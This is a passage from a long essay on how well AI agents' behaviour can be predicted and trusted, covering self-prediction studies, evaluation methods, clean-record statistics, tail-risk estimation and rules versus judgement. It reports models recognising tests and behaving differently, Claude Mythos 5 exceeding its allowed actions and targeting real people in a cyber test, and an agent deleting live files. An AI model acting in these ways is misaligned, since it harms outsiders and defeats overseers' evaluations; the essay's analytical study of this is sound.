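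Asking a model about itself mainly makes its answer more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' estimates for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than those for AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, the models rated themselves higher. A model's assurance that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence. Asking what AI agents in general would do gives a forecast that is about as accurate and less biased.

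The larger models were not clearly better than the smaller ones at predicting themselves. Their advantage was 0.02, with a margin of error wide enough that a modest improvement remains possible.

### Training a model on its own record

A developer could try to make a model better at predicting its own behaviour by training it on its own test results. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, and all four improved at the forecasts they were trained to make. But the training also changed how the models behaved, because a model's behaviour and its predictions about itself depend on the same weights.

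Suppose a model gives in to 40% of objections, and its developer trains it to answer "40%" when asked. If the training also lowers the rate to 25%, the answer is now wrong. The developer could measure the rate again and train the model on the new figure, but that may change the behaviour once more. As with the traffic service's forecasts, the answer is right only at a fixed point, where the model still behaves as the answer says after being trained to give it. In the experiment, one round of training shifted the behaviour that Llama 3.3 70B had to predict by 0.27, but shifted Gemma 4 31B's by only 0.05, so Gemma was already close to a fixed point.

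The benefits were also narrow. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict properties of their own reply to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its descriptions of its general behaviour and its measured behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model already computes much of the information about its next reply when it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that information. The model does not compute, in any single conversation, how often it gives in across hundreds of them.

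### Whether models know something outsiders don't

Earlier studies were more encouraging. The privileged access hypothesis, discussed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is the idea that a model can learn things about itself that an outsider cannot learn from its behaviour. Researchers test this by training a model and a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts itself better than the second predicts it, it may have used inside information. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in 2024.

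*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply to this finding. Models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. Critics who accounted for this similarity found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves. In another apparent success, a model could identify from a sentence it had just written whether its temperature setting was high or low. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that a different model, given the same prompt and sentence, could identify the first model's setting just as well.

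The most favourable recent evidence comes from explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar question, in which one or two facts about the patient were different, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

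gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Explanations from the 18 models produced gains of 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but came from another company or family. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so nearly all the benefit came from information an outsider could also supply.

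Some explanations made the predictions worse. For 5% to 15% of the questions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the car hit the men again.

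Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied oddities in models' replies to real users. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments and trained two small models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a reply. Each model learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign that the models had privileged access to their own behavior.

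The researchers also gave an outside predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or concepts. None of them made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone did. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but hardly ever showed that the first caused the second. The researchers limited the tools to reading the internal activity because changing it would come close to running the experiment.

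*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. That seems fair for particular answers, since models may know slightly more than outsiders about why they gave a particular answer. But there is little evidence that they know more than outsiders about their general habits, which matter more to someone deciding whether to give them a job.

### Learning from a record

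A model's record helps predict its behaviour, but another model can make better predictions from it. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own results under other conditions, the models' forecasts correlated 0.19 with their actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records as an outside analyst, made forecasts that correlated 0.28.

Sometimes a predictor has only a very short record of an agent's behavior, for example when a company's purchasing agent meets an unknown seller's agent. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied how well a predictor can do with records of only a few games per agent. In one type of game, two agents divide a sum of money and lose some of it with each round of delay. In the other, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. Students had built the 91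 agents for a competition. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but differed in their instructions and code, which were not available to the predictor.

The predictor was a statistical model that learns from tables. Each row described the state of the game at one decision, the earlier offers and the conversation so far. Some rows came from games between 13 leading language models, and the rest came from up to 16 earlier games by the agent being predicted. The researchers also used a small language model to process each conversation. They added its internal activity to the row and ignored its prediction of the agent's next move.

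The score for predicting whether an agent would accept an offer is the chance that the predictor rates an accepted offer as more acceptable than a rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the division game, the best version of the predictor scored 0.67 without data from any of the agent's own games and 0.83 with data from 16. In the haggling game, one version started at 0.81 and reached only 0.85. Predictions in the haggling game apparently depended mostly on how agents in general respond to offers, while those in the division game depended more on the individual agent. Removing the label that showed which rows of data came from the same agent lowered the score in the division game from 0.83 to 0.78 but hardly affected the score in the haggling game.

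Gemini 2.5 Flash did less well when it was simply given the 16 games and asked for a prediction, scoring about 0.77 and 0.79. It was especially bad at predicting the size of the next offer. When the agents were dividing $10,000, the full method's typical error was $473, compared with $552 without the small model's internal activity.

Legg's universal predictor would need billions of decisions to predict a large AI model. Shapira and colleagues' predictor can manage with sixteen games because it starts with thousands of decisions by other agents and only has to learn how the new one differs. But it made its predictions from recorded games, so the agents could not react to its predictions. If both sides in a real negotiation used such predictors, they could end up in the same position as the penalty taker and the goalkeeper.

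### Comparing a model with other models

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the best predictor of a model's behaviour was the behaviour of other models, with an average correlation of 0.53. The researchers made this forecast by averaging the other models' measured rates, without asking the model anything.

The correlation varied widely between tests. It was 0.89 for picking high-scoring wrong answers and 0.83 for exam results, because models tend to do badly on the same subjects. But it was −0.09 in a test where the model works for an airline and a customer keeps demanding something that the airline's policy forbids.

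Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own with the formula

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation with other models' average behaviour and c is the highest correlation that noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, other models account for about 44% of the predictable variation, and 56% is specific to the model. The share was only about 4% for exam results, but up to about 97% for the airline agents.

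Self-knowledge would be most useful in cases like the airline test, where a model's behaviour can't be predicted from that of other models. But in that test, the models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of only 0.01 with their behaviour, and 0.11 when they saw how each task began. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, since they had to predict a whole conversation from its opening.

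### Inferring what a model believes

A model's beliefs may help an observer predict its decisions where its descriptions of itself do not. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether an observer can predict a model's decisions by treating it as if it held a degree of belief, whatever happens inside it. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields, which were patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case, they used three separate prompts to ask the model how likely something was, such as that the patient had the disease, and thirteen to ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

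The observer summarises a model's view of each case in a single number z between 0 and 1, its inferred degree of belief. Many of the prompts also imply a threshold τ, the probability above which the model should act. The chance p that it acts is then

logit(p) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). The observer estimates α and β from other cases. A large β means that the model acts almost whenever its belief exceeds the threshold, while a β near zero means that its belief has little effect on what it does.

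Suppose we infer that a model believes a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease, and α is 0. With β = 4, the model orders a test 90% of the time if the threshold is 20%, but only 35% of the time if the threshold is 33%. With β = 1, the figures are 63% and 46%, so the decision is much harder to predict.

Smolin and Wilder tested an observer that inferred each model's beliefs from its answers about probabilities, then used them to predict the model's decisions in cases the observer had not seen. They also tested the reverse, predicting answers about probabilities from decisions. For the most capable models, the observer ranked 80% to 95% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It did much worse with weak models such as Gemma 3 4B.

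The method also worked in new settings for the most capable models, but its predictions became much worse for weaker ones. The researchers described the same choice in three ways: as a threshold, as a statement of how bad each kind of mistake is, and as a bet. A threshold of one third, for example, is equivalent to a missed case being twice as bad as a false alarm, or to a bet that wins two points or loses one. They estimated α and β from two fields and two descriptions, then predicted decisions in the remaining field under the remaining description. Describing the choice as a bet often made weaker models require a higher probability before acting, but it hardly affected the strongest ones.

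This evidence that more capable models act more coherently supports the hope that greater competence can make some behaviour easier to predict. But it covers only single decisions about one unknown fact, and the prompts usually included the model's goal. In longer tasks, an observer may also have to infer the goal.

A single question, "How likely is this?", recovered most of a model's belief. For the best models, the answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. So it seems much more useful to ask a capable model what it thinks about the world than to ask how it will behave, although the two studies used different tasks and scores.

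A model's beliefs can also differ between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and give a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. An observer who has read that reasoning can therefore often predict the model better than one who only knows its answer from another conversation.

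### Which tasks a model will complete

Employers usually also want to know whether an AI agent will succeed. Researchers often answer this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form, an agent with ability a completes a task of difficulty d with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

This has the same form as the Elo formula for chess, with the task in place of the opponent. An agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is one point higher.

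The basic method can only estimate a task's difficulty after several agents have tried it. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, extend it to new coding tasks. A language model extracts features from material such as the problem statement, the existing code, the tests and the solution, and a formula uses them to estimate the task's difficulty. They also rate a model separately from the software that connects it to its tools, so they can predict the success of new combinations of the two. But someone with a new problem doesn't have the solution yet, so only people who design tests have all of the task material. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tries to estimate difficulty from descriptions of the task and its surroundings before any agent attempts it. It uses results for 5,230 tasks and 497 combinations of model and software.

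Knowing that a task is hard doesn't tell you whether a particular attempt is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that researchers can confuse predicting which tasks are hard with predicting which attempts will fail. Suppose half of an agent's attempts are at easy tasks, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and half are at hard tasks, where it succeeds 10% of the time. A predictor that only recognises hard tasks will rate a successful attempt above a failed one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Despite this high score, it can't distinguish between two attempts at the same task, so it can't help a manager decide whether to stop an agent that is already working.

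Users have less information than researchers do. They may assume that an agent that can do one task can do another that looks the same to them, but the renamed parameters show how wrong this can be. Few people would guess that Gemma's description of a piece of code depends on whether a parameter is called "max" or "a". Even experts can be misled by what they know about people, as they were in the Columbia study when they made predictions about the digital twins.

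### Tests and real use

All these methods rely on tests or earlier behaviour, and new situations may differ from both. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write scenarios resembling those in each evaluation and measured how the models behaved in them. This method took the most resources of any in the study, but its results correlated only 0.14 with behaviour in the real evaluation. The correlation was 0.56 in an evaluation about blackmail and other serious misconduct. A test may therefore predict behaviour poorly even when its designer thinks it resembles the real situation.

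A model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. If a model can recognise tests, a test and real use are different situations for it, and its policy may call for different actions in each.

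Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 1% of them, so the tests will understate the problem by a factor of ten. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out this problem in their own study, where several of the larger models never misbehaved in some evaluations, either because they were safe there or because they recognised the test.

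A model can also behave worse because it thinks a situation is not real. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test, though the attempt did no damage. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the testers had allowed in 9 of 43 runs, with internet access on and some of its usual safeguards off.

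The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that ran the test, recreated the situation in a simulation. The researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. In its reasoning, the model frequently concluded, on poor grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. Adding to the summary that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make the model attack less often.

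When a model answers the question "would this be harmful?", it is judging an action, not predicting whether it would take that action itself. People easily mistake a correct judgement for a prediction that the model will refrain, because they expect someone who calls an act harmful to avoid it.

Other models' behaviour would have been a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 attacked a real GitHub project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the task from a certain point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, so a tester could have learned from other models that such an attack was possible.

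Newer models behaved better in the same situation, but that may not mean they are safer. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models noticing the test. One way to find out is to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take misconduct seriously even when a model's reasoning shows it believed it was in a simulation, since Mythos 5 believed that real people were simulated.

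## What trust can rest on without complete prediction

A manager who asks a new colleague to tidy a shared folder can't predict everything the colleague will do, but usually lets them go ahead. Whether it is reasonable to treat an AI assistant the same way depends on what trust requires and what evidence can replace the missing predictions.

### Trusting and relying

Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier describes how Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. People who trust, Baier argues, also count on the other person's goodwill. They let that person look after something they care about, with some freedom to decide how. Parents who trust a babysitter needn't foresee which games the children will play, but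 they do expect the babysitter to know that this freedom doesn't extend to painting the nursery purple, even with the best intentions.

In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment rather than goodwill. To trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to keep it. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and shares it, the others may come to rely on the leftovers, but they can't say their trust was broken on a day when there are none.

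Neither Baier's nor Hawley's account of trust requires exact predictions. For Baier, the truster has to foresee that the other person will take care, within limits they both understand. For Hawley, the truster has to foresee that the other person will keep certain commitments, which is a property prediction.

It is unclear whether a language model can have goodwill or make a commitment. If it can't, users rely on it rather than trust it, and if they trust anyone, it is the company that made the model. Users still need evidence about what the model will do, and they can't fill the gaps in that evidence by assuming that it means well.

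### The pessimistic case

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can show an unpredictable AI system to be safe. To show that a system is safe, its builders have to show that its actions will lead to acceptable outcomes, such as those in which humanity survives, and that is a prediction. Knowing the system's goals would help, but finding them out also takes prediction. The burden of proof lies with the builders. On this view, a system that turns out to be harmless still wasn't safe when it was released if nobody knew then that it was harmless, just as crossing a road blindfolded isn't safe even if no car comes.

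Watching the system closely may not be enough either. Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people react too slowly to supervise advanced AI, and that new abilities can emerge from parts that are harmless on their own. Some abilities probably will surprise observers. But Yampolskiy's definition of monitoring requires accurate predictions for every possible input, and a monitor can be useful without them, just as a smoke alarm is useful even if it misses some fires.

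One reply to the pessimists is that people trust colleagues and board aircraft without foreseeing every response. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves note that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, but that engineers still build reliable calculators.

The reply is weaker for AI, because trust in colleagues draws on things that AI systems may lack. People are alike enough that a manager can often guess what a colleague would never do by imagining being in the same position. This works less well with language models. The experts in the Columbia study could forecast people's reactions but often not those of the digital twins. A colleague also has a long record and remains the same person, whereas a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight. Finally, a colleague who wipes the shared folder may lose a job and a reputation.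 A model has no livelihood at risk, although its developer can lose customers and be held liable in court.

Aircraft don't share our nature or fear punishment, but investigators study every serious crash, and engineers design the parts to behave in ways that can be calculated. Nobody designed a language model's weights to allow such calculations.

So the trust people place in one another doesn't simply carry over to AI, and trust in AI has to rest partly on other evidence. That evidence is easier to get in one respect, because a tester can copy an AI agent and give the copies 10,000 tasks in an afternoon, which no employer can do with a job applicant.

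### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails each task with the same unknown probability p, and one task's result has no bearing on the next. The probability that it completes n tasks without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, such a clean record would be very surprising. The usual standard, 95% confidence, rejects every value of p that would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

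(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it could fail up to 300 times daily. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the tester would need three million tasks without a failure.

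*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, because the estimate would require about 96 deaths.

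Waymo, the robotaxi company, has almost reached the first of these distances. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had been in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 183 and 1,024. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large.

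Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the distance still too short for a meaningful comparison. The newspaper article *Data* describes one death, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. With one failure instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7. Even if this were the only death, the upper limit after 271.3 million miles would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's cars probably also cause fewer deaths, given the drop in serious injuries, but this can't yet be confirmed from the count of deaths.

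*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), an outside study, supports the main result. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars had 4% more crashes, though the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish how far their cars drive.

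Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver may have an old car, so comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo responds with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, raises the harder problem that totals can give too little weight to unusual cases.

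### When the next tasks differ from the last ones

The rule of three assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. Waymo's figures leave out freeways, combine many software versions and come from cities with hardly any snow, so they are weak evidence about how a new version would drive in a blizzard.

Unusual conditions can also make many cars fail together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. They had little trouble for the first few hours, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But in the late afternoon, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked the traffic. Stanford CIS, a law and technology research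 centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to solve if the company handles each car separately. A car's success at one dark junction did not show what would happen when hundreds of cars needed help at once.

A record of clean tasks is weaker evidence when many of the tasks are alike. Suppose the 10,000 clean tasks consist of 100 kinds of task, with 100 examples of each, and the assistant always handles tasks of the same kind in the same way. The tester has then made only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate for new kinds of task is about 3% instead of 0.03%. This matters more for AI than for people because copies of a model all share the same weaknesses, unlike a group of employees.

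The bound no longer holds when someone deliberately searches for failures. If one prompt in a million makes an assistant reveal a password, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts will probably miss all such prompts, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time.

The calculation is still useful despite these problems. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, accepts that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but points out that a claim without enough evidence even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. The contributor also suggests asking how much a driving record adds to what engineers already know, since nobody puts a car on the road without first taking many precautions. For example, suppose the only possible death rates are 0.1 and 2 per 100 million miles, and design reviews and simulations have made engineers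 90% sure of the lower one. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be about 98% sure. If they had started at 50%, they would only reach 87%.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

A clean record contains little information because each task shows only whether the agent passed or failed. A tester can often learn more about a language model by measuring how close it came to failing.

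Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a given query produces a harmful reply, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This probability may be one in a million, so that the query looks harmless when the tester tries it once. Much of the danger usually comes from the few riskiest queries, and the larger the number of queries, the riskier the worst of them tends to be. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

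−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

In a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful reply once in 10^6 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10^5. The exponent has fallen by a sixth, from 6 to 5. The pattern implies that it falls by a sixth of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 4.17 for 10,000 queries and 3.47 for 100,000. The tester would therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to produce a harmful reply about once in 3,000 attempts, despite having tried far fewer queries.

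When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but a forecast of 300 failures a day could mean anywhere from 30 to 3,000. In tests on the single riskiest query, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The method also assumes the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, so it accounts for the size of the test but not for changed conditions.

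*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the amount of testing further. A model may give a harmful reply to the same query only once in 10,000 or more attempts. The paper's method estimates such probabilities with 5% of the samples that plain repetition would need.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare prompts in stages. Suppose a tester wants to know how often random prompts make a model write an absurdly long reply. The tester tries 100 prompts, keeps the 10 with the longest replies, and varies them to get 100 prompts whose replies are all at least that long. After doing this once more, the tester finds that 20 of the latest 100 replies exceed the limit. The estimate is

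0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002

or one prompt in 500. The tester has used about 300 prompts, and 300 random ones would quite likely have produced no such reply at all.

Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 prompts to make such estimates for models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their random prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the estimates changed substantially when they generated the strings differently, so they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method is better suited to comparing models, and so far they have tried it only on overlong and repetitive replies.

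All these estimates also depend on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere, which a model that recognises tests may not do.

### Systems that people can check

A proof can cover situations that nobody has tried. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers can choose to build programs they can check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might output 1.3, which is not a valid probability. If the last step replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, the output will be between 0 and 1 for every picture, even if nobody understands how the network works.

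The proof does not establish whether the picture shows a cat. To have a second program judge an assistant's outputs, somebody has to write one that recognises harm, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty.

The judge may also miss harm that spans several commands. If it examines them one at a time, it may approve an assistant's request to copy a private file into a folder and its later request to publish that folder, which together expose the file. Melo and colleagues note that a guarantee about a model's single outputs doesn't automatically extend to an agent that runs the model in a loop. They recommend capping the number of steps and keeping the set of possible final states small enough for specialists to examine each one, perhaps 32.

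A proof can also be correct but cover the wrong condition. Suppose someone had proved that the coding agent in the 2026 incident would delete only items whose addresses were inside the test environment. The agent could still have deleted all 48,218 of the developer's live files, because the junctions made them appear at such addresses.

### Keeping to known situations

If a record or proof covers only some situations, one option is to use the agent only in those. IIHS explains that Waymo's cars are at "Level 4" of the industry's scale, which means they drive without supervision, but only under certain conditions. No car has reached Level 5, which would cover all conditions. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars deal with construction sites. According to *Data*, federal records show no crash in Phoenix involving a Waymo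 car and freeway construction, so the company seems to have acted before any such crash happened there.

This approach requires someone to notice when the situation changes. A car can detect a dark traffic light, but Summer Yue's email agent gave no sign that her real inbox was outside the range she had tested. The person responsible needs to know which differences matter, but usually doesn't.

The agent also needs something safe to do when it reaches the edge of the known range. Stopping to ask for help is sensible for one car at one junction, but it caused the problem during the San Francisco power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

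### Limiting what an error can cost

People can also accept that an agent will fail and make the failures cheap. The expected daily loss is

tasks per day × failure rate × cost per failure

Take the agent that might fail 300 times in a million tasks. If each failure deletes a file that someone can restore from a backup in a minute, restoring the files takes five hours of work a day. If each failure sends $10,000 to the wrong account, the failures cost $3 million. A bank that limits each payment to $50 reduces the loss to $15,000 without making the agent any more predictable.

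Such limits work best for losses that are small, separate and reversible. They work better for a deleted draft, which a backup can restore, than for a leaked secret, which nobody can make private again. Small losses can add up if an error repeats thousands of times before anyone notices. The losses may also fall on outsiders who never agreed to the risk, like those Claude Mythos 5 targeted during the British test in July 2026.

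The limit itself must also hold. A spending cap that the bank's own software enforces doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour, but if an employee can lift the cap on request, a persuasive agent might talk them into it.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is strongest where the possible harm can't be limited. Human extinction can't be undone, and nobody can measure its likelihood through repeated trials. They therefore ask for a provable margin of error. If nobody can supply one, they want researchers and governments to concentrate on preventing highly general AI systems, while people use AI for specific tasks. They admit that it would be hard to tell dangerous research from harmless research, and that a ban would need the agreement of all the major powers.

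Demanding proof is reasonable when an error could do great damage. An assistant that tidies folders may not need the same proof if its permissions and backups really limit the damage. The hard cases are those where an agent's makers can't tell how much damage it could do.

### Rules or judgement

Developers also have to decide what kind of behaviour to train. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, describes two approaches. A developer can train a model to follow clear rules, or try to give it good values and the judgement to apply them in context.

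Anthropic concedes that rules can make a model's actions more predictable, but mostly prefers judgement, because rules fail in situations that their writers didn't foresee. Suppose an assistant must never delete a file without asking. One night, while everyone is asleep, a faulty program fills the disk with junk, and the company's website will go down unless the assistant clears some space. A sensible colleague would delete the junk, but an assistant that follows the rule would let the website go down. A badly worded rule can also permit what it was meant to prevent. For example, the assistant could empty a file without asking, because the rule only covers deleting.

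Another of Anthropic's reasons is that a model may learn a broader lesson from a narrow rule. If developers train it to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the user, it may learn that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. The company said in a statement reported by Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to cope with new situations.

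The constitution contains some fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic thinks rules make most sense where errors would be so harmful that predictability becomes essential, or where people would otherwise have a reason to keep trying to argue the model out of its position.

If a model follows a rule, the rule gives anyone predicting the model a ready-made property prediction. If the model uses judgement, the prediction is closer to an outcome prediction, that the assistant will do whatever serves its user well. That prediction is only as good as the predictor's knowledge of the model's values and competence, and asking the model about its values helps little because models describe their own behaviour poorly. Outsiders can also check a rule more easily. Anyone can see from the logs whether the assistant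 deleted a file without asking, but two careful readers may disagree about whether it showed good judgement.

In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany makes the related criticism that many parts of Claude's constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules. Shany still welcomes the document as a contribution to accountability because it ranks priorities, defines its terms and gives many examples, but says it could have been more transparent. On Hawley's account, publishing such a document matters because it gives users commitments they can hold the company to, even if the model itself can't make any.

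The commentary *It’s a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics* raises a different worry, which its author admits is vague, about an AI that applies a single set of beliefs everywhere it can. For example, when one manager misjudges a case, other managers may judge it correctly, but every copy of a model is likely to make the same mistake.

The more basic objection is that neither a written rule nor a written principle guarantees behaviour. Yue's agent had a clear rule, to ask before deleting, and lost it when the software condensed its text. Trained assistants sensibly handle a great many requests that never appeared in their training, so Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go too far when they call training on human feedback essentially worthless for prediction because nothing ensures that its lessons carry over to real use. But a developer who wants the certainty of a rule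 has to enforce it outside the model, for example by withholding permission to delete. This is practical only for the few actions that the developer can name in advance. For everything else the assistant has to use judgement, which people can assess only from its record.
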